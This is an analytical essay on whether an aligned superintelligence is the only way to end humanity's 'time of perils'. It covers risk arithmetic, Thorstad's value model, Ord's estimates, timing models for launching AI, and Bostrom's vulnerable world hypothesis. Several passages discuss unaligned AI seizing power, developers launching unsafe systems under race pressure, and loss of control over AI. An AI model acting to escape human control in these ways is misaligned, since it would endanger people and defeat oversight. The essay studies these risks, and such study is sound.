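# Whether Only Superintelligent Defense Can End a Technological Time of Perils

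## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

A time of perils is a period during which a civilization runs an unusually high risk of destroying itself, and after which, if it survives, the risk falls to a low level. Many people who study large-scale risks think that humanity entered one with the atomic bomb, and that synthetic biology, artificial intelligence (AI) and future technologies will prolong it. They disagree about how it could end. Some place their hopes in an AI far more capable than any human, provided that it reliably does what its makers intend, because they doubt that ordinary institutions could guard against every new danger for centuries. Is such an AI the only way out, or could a richer, better governed or better defended civilization reach safety without it?

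### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "the time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines a sequence of events that might repeat itself on many worlds. Life evolves, intelligence appears, and an intelligent species discovers laws of nature that allow it to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some species "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through this period, while others perish. To show that humanity had reached this stage, Sagan pointed to how long people had taken to recognize the dangers of their own technology. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before scientists found, in 1974, that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand what a nuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. Given these delays, Sagan thought it likely that other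 dangers of our own making were still undiscovered, and that some might be worse.

Sagan proposed two remedies. One was rapid change in government, industry, economics and ethics, so that people would learn to restrain themselves. The other was to settle other worlds, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Neither remedy involves superintelligent machines.

In 2011, the philosopher Derek Parfit contributed the related idea that the present may be an especially influential time, which he called the "hinge of history". A time can be influential without being dangerous. For example, a generation that wrote a lasting constitution for the whole world would be influential even if nothing threatened it.

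The philosopher Toby Ord made danger central again. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes of "our time of perils" and calls the period the Precipice. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that it began when the atomic bomb raised the risks people pose to themselves above the background of natural risks such as asteroids. Like Sagan, he traces the trouble to power that has outgrown wisdom. He pictures the precipice as a dangerous stretch of a longer journey, so turning back is no solution, and the way past it is to reach a condition he calls existential security. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

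Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a skeptical study of the value of reducing existential risk, explicitly stated the time of perils hypothesis that this risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives. The hypothesis does not specify what would cause the drop. Superintelligence is one of several candidates, and it entered the discussion late.

### The basic terms

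*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that could never fall. A war that killed billions would be one only if civilization never recovered. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries.

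A *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Spreading Ord's one in six evenly over a century gives a hazard rate of about 0.18 percent a year, or roughly 1 in 550.

But Ord does not think the risk is evenly spread, and a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is useful here. *State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, an asteroid may hit the Earth in any year that humanity has no defenses against one. *Transition risk*, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, however long that takes. The standard example is switching on the first superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the two with the choices of a patient who has severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient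 runs a small risk of death every day, which adds up over time. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but a patient who survives it has years of better health ahead. Delay therefore adds to a state risk but can reduce a transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

An *aligned superintelligence* is an AI that is far more capable than any human or institution in nearly every field and reliably acts as intended. Such a system might design a vaccine against a new virus faster than all the world's laboratories together, and it would not use the same knowledge to design the virus unless its overseers wanted it to. An unaligned superintelligence would itself be an existential risk, and Ord estimates that it is the largest one, with a one in ten chance of catastrophe over the century.

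A *singleton* is a single decision-making authority, human or AI, with effective global control. A world government that could stop any country from building nuclear weapons would be one. Superintelligence and singletons often appear in the same arguments, but either could exist without the other. Several superintelligent systems might share the world with several governments, and a world government might consist entirely of people. In a footnote setting aside the AI route out of the time of perils, Thorstad gives the example of an AI that puts civilization under the control of one entity able to manage existential risks. If that control is what makes the world safe, an advocate of superintelligence still has to explain why a human authority could not exercise it.

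### Four parts that can fail separately

The claim that only superintelligent defense can end the time of perils has four parts:

1. Yearly risk is high now.
2. It will not fall by itself.
3. An aligned superintelligence would bring it down and keep it down.
4. Nothing less would.

*Yearly risk is high now.* The relevant risk is the risk humanity faces without superintelligence, so it excludes the danger from superintelligence itself. Excluding that danger lowers the estimate considerably. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) does this with Ord's estimates. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, and all natural risks together carry about 1 in 10,000. McAleese puts the total for these state risks at only 0.003 percent a year. Almost all the remaining risk comes from technologies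 that are still developing. Engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 chance this century, and two groups of other man-made risks, many of them unforeseen, carry 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Treated as independent, these three come to about 8 percent this century.

So even on the estimates that most support alarm, the first part of the claim rests on technologies that are immature or unknown. McAleese classifies them as step risks, which seems only half right. Inventing a cheap way to make a pandemic virus is a single event, but the danger from the thousands of people who could then use it is lasting. McAleese himself describes a future in which synthetic biology might let anyone cause an existential catastrophe. If the danger ends once a technology has safely arrived, humanity could manage it by introducing each new technology slowly. But if the danger lasts as long as the knowledge does, someone has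 to guard against it permanently, which makes the case for a guardian that never tires much stronger.

*Risk will not fall by itself.* Thorstad points out that people who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, and by the same reasoning, risk will keep rising as technology grows more powerful. Bostrom agrees that without superintelligence, the ongoing risk "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. In a comment reproduced in the *Time of perils* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the researcher Carl Shulman instead predicts that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. His seven reasons include cheap and ubiquitous detection of pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space. The sixth is aligned AI, and the seventh,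 stable policies that might include AI police enforcing treaties for billions of years, also relies on it. Little on this list would happen without effort, since someone must build the detectors and pay for them. Shulman's forecast is best read as denying that reducing risk must depend entirely on superintelligence.

The claim that an aligned superintelligence would bring existential risk down and keep it down has two parts, and a system could achieve one without the other. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might neutralize the other existential risks. But it accepts his point that removing some risks is not enough if others persist, and neither is suppressing them temporarily. A superintelligence that protected the world for two centuries and then broke down or fell into the wrong hands would only have interrupted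 the time of perils.

The assertion that nothing less than superintelligent defense would end the time of perils is a universal negative, which makes it by far the hardest part of the claim to establish. One workable alternative would refute it, and so would a successful combination of measures that are each insufficient alone. Showing that wealth, treaties and vaccines each fall short does not show that they would fall short together. A person can accept the rest of the claim and still reject this part.

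### Sufficient, best or necessary

Writers who look to superintelligence to end the time of perils often leave unclear how much they are claiming. They may mean that it would be *sufficient*, so that building and aligning it would end the danger. They may mean that it is the *fastest or most reliable* of several routes. Or they may mean that it is *necessary*, so that a civilization without it stays in danger until a catastrophe happens. Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other, because superintelligence might be one of several things that could end the danger, or it might be required but not enough on its own.

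McAleese claims, almost by definition, that an aligned superintelligence would be sufficient to end the time of perils. On this view, total existential risk would probably stop growing after the first superintelligence appears, either because a catastrophe has already happened or because the system can prevent all further ones. An aligned superintelligence would not itself be a threat, and it "would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". But McAleese follows Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. That definition doesn't guarantee the factories, legal authority or time needed to protect a planet, so separate arguments are needed to show that a superintelligence would have them.

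Elsewhere in the same report, McAleese is more careful, claiming that superintelligence would improve humanity's odds without calling it the only way to survive other dangerous technologies. McAleese writes that an aligned superintelligence would "probably increase the probability" of surviving their arrival, and that humanity alone "might not be competent enough" to develop them safely. McAleese also suggests that a world where destructive technology is widely available might need universal surveillance or much better global coordination, and recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom has also been cautious recently, writing that developing superintelligence offers "a chance to eliminate or greatly mitigate" the threats that already exist.

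The case for superintelligence as the *best available* exit can start from nuclear weapons alone. Nuclear arsenals impose a state risk, and they also magnify other troubles, because a financial, ecological or diplomatic crisis that was once survivable can now end in a nuclear exchange. Unless something changes, an accident or an escalation will come sooner or later. Social change could reduce the danger. In a modern economy wealth comes more from skill than from land, so conquest is less profitable, while trade and personal ties among national elites give countries more to lose from war. This seemed to be working from 1991 to the mid-2010s. Then Russia went to war in Ukraine, power in China passed from a collective leadership to one man, and North Korea enlarged its arsenal. If decades of progress can unravel in under ten years, the argument continues, human institutions are too error-prone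 to manage nuclear weapons safely. A superhuman AI would forecast better, devise better settlements and have no national or factional interest of its own, which would give governments a reason to follow its advice. On this view, gambling on AI is more prudent than continuing to rely on human institutions.

Someone who argues this way can still grant that the social route might eventually succeed, and that missile defenses, dispersed industry and synthetic food would help in the meantime. The argument therefore supports ranking superintelligent defense above other ways out of the time of perils, but falls well short of showing that it is the only one. It also has two weak points. First, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI, so anyone who accepts his figures would be swapping a small existential risk for a large one. The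 trade looks better to someone who mainly fears a war that kills billions without causing extinction. Second, an AI that is not human could still serve the interests of the company or state that built it.

Fewer people openly defend the necessity claim. Rhys Bernard's *Charting the Precipice* (2023) describes a version of the time of perils in which humanity has a very long and valuable future if it develops aligned AI, but otherwise likely suffers an existential catastrophe, such as one from unaligned AI. The argument for necessity is that lesser defenses only delay catastrophe. Human institutions make mistakes, and even rare mistakes eventually lead to disaster, so lasting safety would require reliability that only a superintelligence could reach.

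Readers of Thorstad's work have already argued over this step. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, a forum post on the same argument, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the arguments for an end to the perils that don't appeal to AI are too weak. He left the AI route out of his discussion and did not argue that it works. One commenter objected that rejecting a few specific alternatives did not show that AI was the only possible ground. The commenter thought people organized in novel ways could probably form extremely robust, error-correcting systems, though such systems are far out of reach at present and might count as "AI" under a broad enough definition. The commenter still considered the AI argument the strongest by some way. These views are consistent, since AI can be the best ground for expecting an end to the perils without being a necessary one.

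The difference matters most for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. If superintelligence is necessary, no other policy can remove the danger of each year without it, and a permanent ban would leave humanity in that danger indefinitely. If it is not, governments could cut much of the danger of waiting by other means, such as defenses against pandemics or better control of nuclear weapons, and spend the time making AI safer. On McAleese's figures, humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk if it faced only state risks, but the risks from other new technologies make so long a wait unwise. Much of Bostrom's case for moving reasonably soon rests on a separate harm of delay. He notes that disease, aging and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, and he hopes superintelligence could save many of them. Those deaths could continue even if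 civilization were perfectly safe without superintelligence, so they have no bearing on whether only superintelligent defense would work.

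## How annual risk adds up and how far it must fall

The argument that lesser defenses only delay catastrophe rests on arithmetic. A small yearly risk that never goes away makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough time. The same arithmetic shows how far and how fast the risk would have to fall for a civilization to escape.

### From a yearly rate to long-run survival

Suppose a civilization faces a hazard rate *h*. Its chance of getting through a short interval of length Δ is 1 − *h*Δ, and its chance of getting through many intervals in a row is the product of all these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a small number *x*, the logarithm of 1 − *x* is very nearly −*x*, so the logarithm of the survival chance is minus the sum of all the *h*Δ terms. Call that sum *H*, the cumulative hazard. Then:

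chance of survival = e^(−*H*)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of rules for slowing down AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard *H* is then 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The two numbers are nearly equal when *H* is small, but the gap widens as *H* grows, because *H* can rise without limit while a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

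In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of dangerous technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that a civilization has some chance of never destroying itself only if *H* is finite over all future years. Three invented hazard rates, each starting at 0.2 percent a year, show what this requires.

| Path of the yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
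|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Halves every 50 years | 10% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Halves in 50 years, then in 100, then in 200, and so on | 10% | 26% | 41% | 100% |

On the constant path, *H* grows by 0.2 every century without limit. When the hazard halves every 50 years, *H* approaches 0.002 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The total risk for all time is then about 13 percent, most of it in the first century.

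In the last row, the hazard also falls toward zero, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and the small remaining risks still add up to an infinite *H*. Over the first hundred years, the two declining paths carry almost the same total risk. A century of falling danger would therefore be weak evidence that the time of perils had ended for good, because *H* stays finite only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough.

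Halting technological progress would not solve the problem. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so a world whose technology stopped advancing would keep its current rate permanently. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would then live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

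"Ever" is an idealization, since nature would eventually end even a civilization that never harmed itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set natural dangers aside, citing an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the annual risk from them is below 1 in 870,000. That figure is a useful benchmark because a civilization that cut its self-made risk to that level would last 870,000 years on average, and few people would deny that its time of perils was over.

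Surviving for longer requires a much lower risk per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a future of a billion years. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Thorstad's point is that such a tiny improvement in the odds would take an enormous reduction in the risk of each century, although advocates of reducing existential risk sometimes present it as a modest goal.

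### Why partial protection leaves a floor

Dangers come from several sources, and their hazard rates add. Suppose that engineered pandemics carry a yearly hazard of 0.10 percent, war 0.05 percent and unknown technologies 0.03 percent, for a total of 0.18 percent. If vaccines, detectors and protective equipment removed 90 percent of the pandemic risk, that would be a historic success, but it would only halve the total, to 0.09 percent. Over a thousand years, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 83 percent to 59 percent. Even perfect protection against pandemics would leave a yearly hazard of 0.08 percent from war and unknown technologies.

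Cutting every risk by 90 percent would do better, leaving a total risk of 0.018 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe would still reach 83 percent, but after ten thousand years instead of one thousand. Any fixed percentage cut delays catastrophe without preventing it, so permanent safety requires protection that keeps improving.

Thorstad shows how much this matters with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity. They assume that the money would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent, and that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years. On one of their three estimates of biological risk, the program costs between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad then adds the other existential risks. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises about 400 times,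 to between $12,500 and $625,000, because most of the people saved from a pandemic soon lose their future to something else. If the total is 1 percent per century, the cost hardly changes.

This supports the case for superintelligent defense. Specialists can design vaccines and treaties only for dangers they understand, which excludes technologies nobody has thought of. In the example, unknown technologies would still bring a 26 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years if humanity eliminated war and pandemics. A defender able to recognize and counter any new danger could lower that risk, whereas a collection of separate programs might not.

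Adding up the risks from each source can mislead, though, because the sources affect one another. A war might lead a desperate government to release a biological weapon, so preventing wars would also reduce the risk of pandemics. Institutions that handle one new technology well might also handle the next. In that case, a combination of ordinary measures would achieve more than the separate figures suggest. The floor also applies to superintelligence. If a superintelligence removed every other danger but had a 0.001 percent chance each year of failing disastrously, catastrophe would become more likely than not within 70,000 years.

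### Thorstad's model of the time of perils

In *High risk, low reward* Thorstad puts two quantities at the center of the question: how long the perils last and how much risk remains afterward. His model counts in centuries. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*. Existential risk is *r* per century for the first *N* centuries, and then drops to a post-peril risk of *q* per century for good. The expected value of the future is:

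*v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] × (1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × *v* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

The part before the plus sign is the value of the perilous centuries, and the part after it is the chance of surviving them all multiplied by the value of a safe future. A safe future is worth roughly *v*/*q*, because a civilization with a risk of *q* per century lasts about 1/*q* centuries on average.

Suppose now that someone can cut the risk in the present century by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in any later century. The gain is:

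*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10 percent cut when the perilous risk is 20 percent per century. In the table below, 1 equals the value of the present century.

| Post-peril risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
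| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A cut in risk that is worth 16 centuries when the post-peril risk is 0.1 percent is worth only 1.6 centuries when that risk is 1 percent. A longer period of peril reduces the value of the cut just as much. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

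Thorstad challenges the thesis that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. He argues that high estimates of current risk, which many people think support this thesis, undermine it unless the danger is about to fall steeply, because saving humanity from one catastrophe is worth less when another is likely to follow. His conclusion depends on how one values future centuries, but that valuation has no bearing on which defenses could make the danger fall.

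Any proposed exit from the time of perils, superintelligent or not, has to come soon enough and leave little enough risk behind. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries of peril and an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, so an exit that needed a thousand years of gradual political progress would usually come too late. Even after a quick exit, a remaining risk of 1 percent per century would give civilization only about ten thousand years on average.

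The model's most questionable assumption is that post-peril risk stays constant. Engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and computers by factors of many thousands, and a civilization that had already lowered its risk once might keep lowering it. If post-peril risk kept falling fast enough, *H* would be finite, which is impossible at any constant rate. But anyone who expects such a fall has to explain what would sustain it, and Thorstad doubts the usual explanations that rely on wealth or wisdom.

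### How high the risk is now

Thorstad uses 20 percent per century as a round number for the pessimistic view of risk during the time of perils. Ord's estimate of one in six is close to that, and he also gives estimates by source. Each estimate converts to the following constant yearly hazard.

| Source | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
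| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

The relevant risk is the one humanity faces without superintelligence, so the entry for AI has to be removed. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, subtracts one in ten from one in six to get one in fifteen, which he converts to 0.08 percent a year. Adding up the other rows instead gives about 0.09 percent; the difference comes from rounding.

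At 0.08 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent over a century and 55 percent over a millennium, reaching 50 percent after nearly 870 years. This annual rate is still about 700 times the upper estimate for natural hazards, so it has a long way to fall, but humanity would probably have centuries to lower it. Humanity would have a 45 percent chance of surviving ten centuries of peril at this rate, but little chance at Thorstad's 20 percent.

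How much to subtract is uncertain. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, points out that Ord does not define exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might include only systems that seize power for their own goals, or also systems that serve a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. Weaker AI could cause some of these harms, which would then belong to the background risk that remains without superintelligence. The subtraction also assumes that people can choose whether to build superintelligence. If rivals will build dangerous systems anyway, an aligned superintelligence might help prevent the danger from those systems.

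The non-AI total rests on thin evidence. Unforeseen and "other" man-made risks make up nearly 60 percent of it, and the "other" group includes lasting tyranny, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute about 3 percent. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On his original figures, even doubling the nuclear risk would barely change the total.

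Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that range to the whole non-AI rate gives a 23 to 91 percent chance of catastrophe over a millennium. MichaelA doubts that anyone can know these risks even to within a factor of ten. The pseudonymous writer titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that records of terrorist attacks can support estimates of how often attacks of a familiar size will occur, but become unreliable at the scale of extinction. Anyone who estimates many dangers with large errors and then worries most about the highest figures will also tend to pick out the dangers they have overestimated.

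Ord's one-in-six estimate also assumes that people will come to recognize these dangers and act on them. He would put the risk about twice as high if they carried on as usual. So his figure already accounts for some of the ordinary protection whose usefulness is in dispute.

For pandemics, Clancy relies instead on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated 59 questions about long-run dangers and revised their forecasts after reading one another's arguments. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in the subjects. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median specialist gave about 10 percent.

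The two groups disagree much more sharply about extinction. Clancy uses their answers to derive a yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens, starting in the late 2030s, when he assumes the technology will cross a dangerous threshold. The superforecasters' figure is 0.0002 percent a year, and the specialists' is 0.0228 percent. Over a thousand years, those rates give a 0.2 percent and a 20 percent chance of extinction, respectively. The specialists' estimate is not far below Ord's. If the superforecasters are right, humanity could live with engineered pathogens for thousands of years at little existential risk.

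Clancy regards these as the best forecasts available and leans toward those of the superforecasters. He stresses that only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. His yearly rates depend on several of his own assumptions, including how many people an average pandemic of each size would kill.

The tournament's forecasts cannot settle whether pandemic risk would fall without superintelligence. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity of 0.18 percent up to 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050, and only 0.05 percent in the second half of the century. Some forecasters may have expected AI to transform the world before 2100, which could explain the low forecast for later decades. Clancy corrects for this when he estimates the danger in a world without such a transformation, and he then assumes that the higher risk lasts until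 civilization changes in some major way.

### When waiting is worse than a dangerous system

The background risk matters for AI policy because it determines how much risk a delay adds. One can express a transition risk as the number of years of background risk that would add up to the same *H*. At 0.08 percent a year, Ord's one in ten for AI equals about 130 years of waiting. In a worked example that Gan adopts, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if companies develop it at full speed, which equals more than 1,700 years of waiting. In Gan's model, the risk drops to 8 percent if a developer puts safety research first and reaches each later stage at most a year behind schedule, provided that safety research is productive enough. A year's delay would add less than a tenth of a percentage point of background risk.

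This comparison leads to a general rule. Let *S* be the chance that civilization survives without superintelligence until some date, and let *p* be the chance that a system switched on at that date turns out to be aligned. Assume that an aligned system ends all further risk and an unaligned one ends civilization. The chance of success is *S* × *p*. Another year of waiting lowers *S* by the hazard rate and raises *p* if researchers make progress, so waiting improves the chance of success as long as *p* grows by a larger percentage than *S* shrinks. This condition also appears in Bostrom's paper on timing, and Gan applies a version of it to pauses in AI development.

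Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and research cuts the chance of an unaligned system by a tenth each year. The best time to switch the system on is when that chance has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that would take roughly 40 years. If research cuts the chance by only a hundredth each year, the best time is at about 9 percent, because beyond that point safety improves too slowly to justify further exposure to the background hazard. A government that cares mainly about its own survival might count a hazard of 1 percent a year, and would then accept a 9 percent risk of an unaligned system even if research cuts that risk by a tenth each year.

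The same model yields the most rigorous argument for eventually relying on superintelligence. If the background hazard never drops below some positive level, *S* shrinks toward zero, and civilization will almost certainly not survive an indefinite wait. At some point, switching on even a dangerous system becomes better than waiting longer. Suppose the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year and today's system has only a one in four chance of being aligned. Waiting more than about 1,400 years would then be worse than switching it on today, even if the later system were perfectly safe, because civilization would have less than a one in four chance of surviving that long.

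The argument depends on the premise that risk cannot keep falling without superintelligence, which is what the necessity claim has to prove. If there is no floor, and the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every 50 years, a civilization that never builds the system has an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If that survival counts as a success, switching on a system with more than a 13 percent chance of being unaligned would make the civilization's prospects worse. The acceptable risk shrinks as the world becomes safer. After about 190 years, even a 1 percent chance of an unaligned system would be more dangerous than all the background risk still to come.

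## Why new technology might keep risk high

Waiting without superintelligence is almost certain to end in disaster only if the background hazard never falls below some positive level. The best-known reason to expect the hazard to stay that high is that research may eventually produce a technology too dangerous for any society organized like today's. Bostrom develops this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and considers what could protect a civilization that made such a discovery.

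### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or gray (mildly harmful or mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

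His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough.

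Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he had convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Spies, leaks and foreign scientists would also have spread the knowledge. Banning the ingredients would have failed too, since glass and batteries are everywhere and civilization depends on metal. In the optimistic version of the story, people lose many cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, nuclear civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and batteries.

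Nobody could have known in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), a response to the paper, the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The main obstacle to making a bomb is the scarcity of suitable material, which might not have been scarce if physics were slightly different.

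### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a world that has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition, which describes the present world, by three features:

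1. *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
2. *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism solves problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when they believe their security is at stake.
3. *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

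Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less.

Still, this threshold is far below existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know what could justify drastic political change, and many people would accept such change to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. He also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe. Since the time of perils concerns existential risk, only the stronger version would directly show that this period cannot end by itself.

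The hypothesis also doesn't specify when technology would reach the dangerous level. That might be ten years away or a thousand, so the hypothesis alone implies no particular hazard rate. Bostrom doesn't argue that the hypothesis is true. He considers the question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is a *Type-1* vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization. The attackers are individuals or small groups with very unusual motives, such as ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would act this way and could not be deterred. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because hundreds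 of separate attacks on cities would be enough to devastate civilization.

A weapon that is harder to make can pose as much risk if it is more destructive, and vice versa. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

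In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each government would then have had reason to attack for fear that the other was about to.

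A race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of vulnerability. Bostrom notes that the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. So the technology that some people hope will end the time of perils could be a black ball. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a related "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access that misalignment or a malfunction alone could cause people to lose control.

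*Type-2b* vulnerabilities arise when many people each have a reason to do a little harm, and the combined harm is devastating. An example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Ordinary desires for money, comfort and convenience would be enough to cause such a catastrophe, even if nobody wanted it.

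In a *Type-0* vulnerability, a technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning people cause devastation by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists on the US bomb project correctly calculated before the first nuclear test that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but the 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because scientists had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

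In a Type-0 case, even decision-makers who cooperated well would have gone ahead, because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms. A reckless gamble taken under competitive pressure would not count, since better coordination might have prevented it.

### Why milder remedies give only partial protection

Under the hypothesis, devastation depends on continued technological development and the three features of the semi-anarchic condition. This leaves four general ways to escape: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively. Bostrom argues that the first two offer limited protection, which leaves policing and governance.

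Giving up research altogether would require almost everyone to stop inventing things. Permanent stagnation would also be an existential catastrophe by his definition, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could. Giving up selected lines of research is more promising. For example, cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers would make nuclear weapons easier to obtain, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

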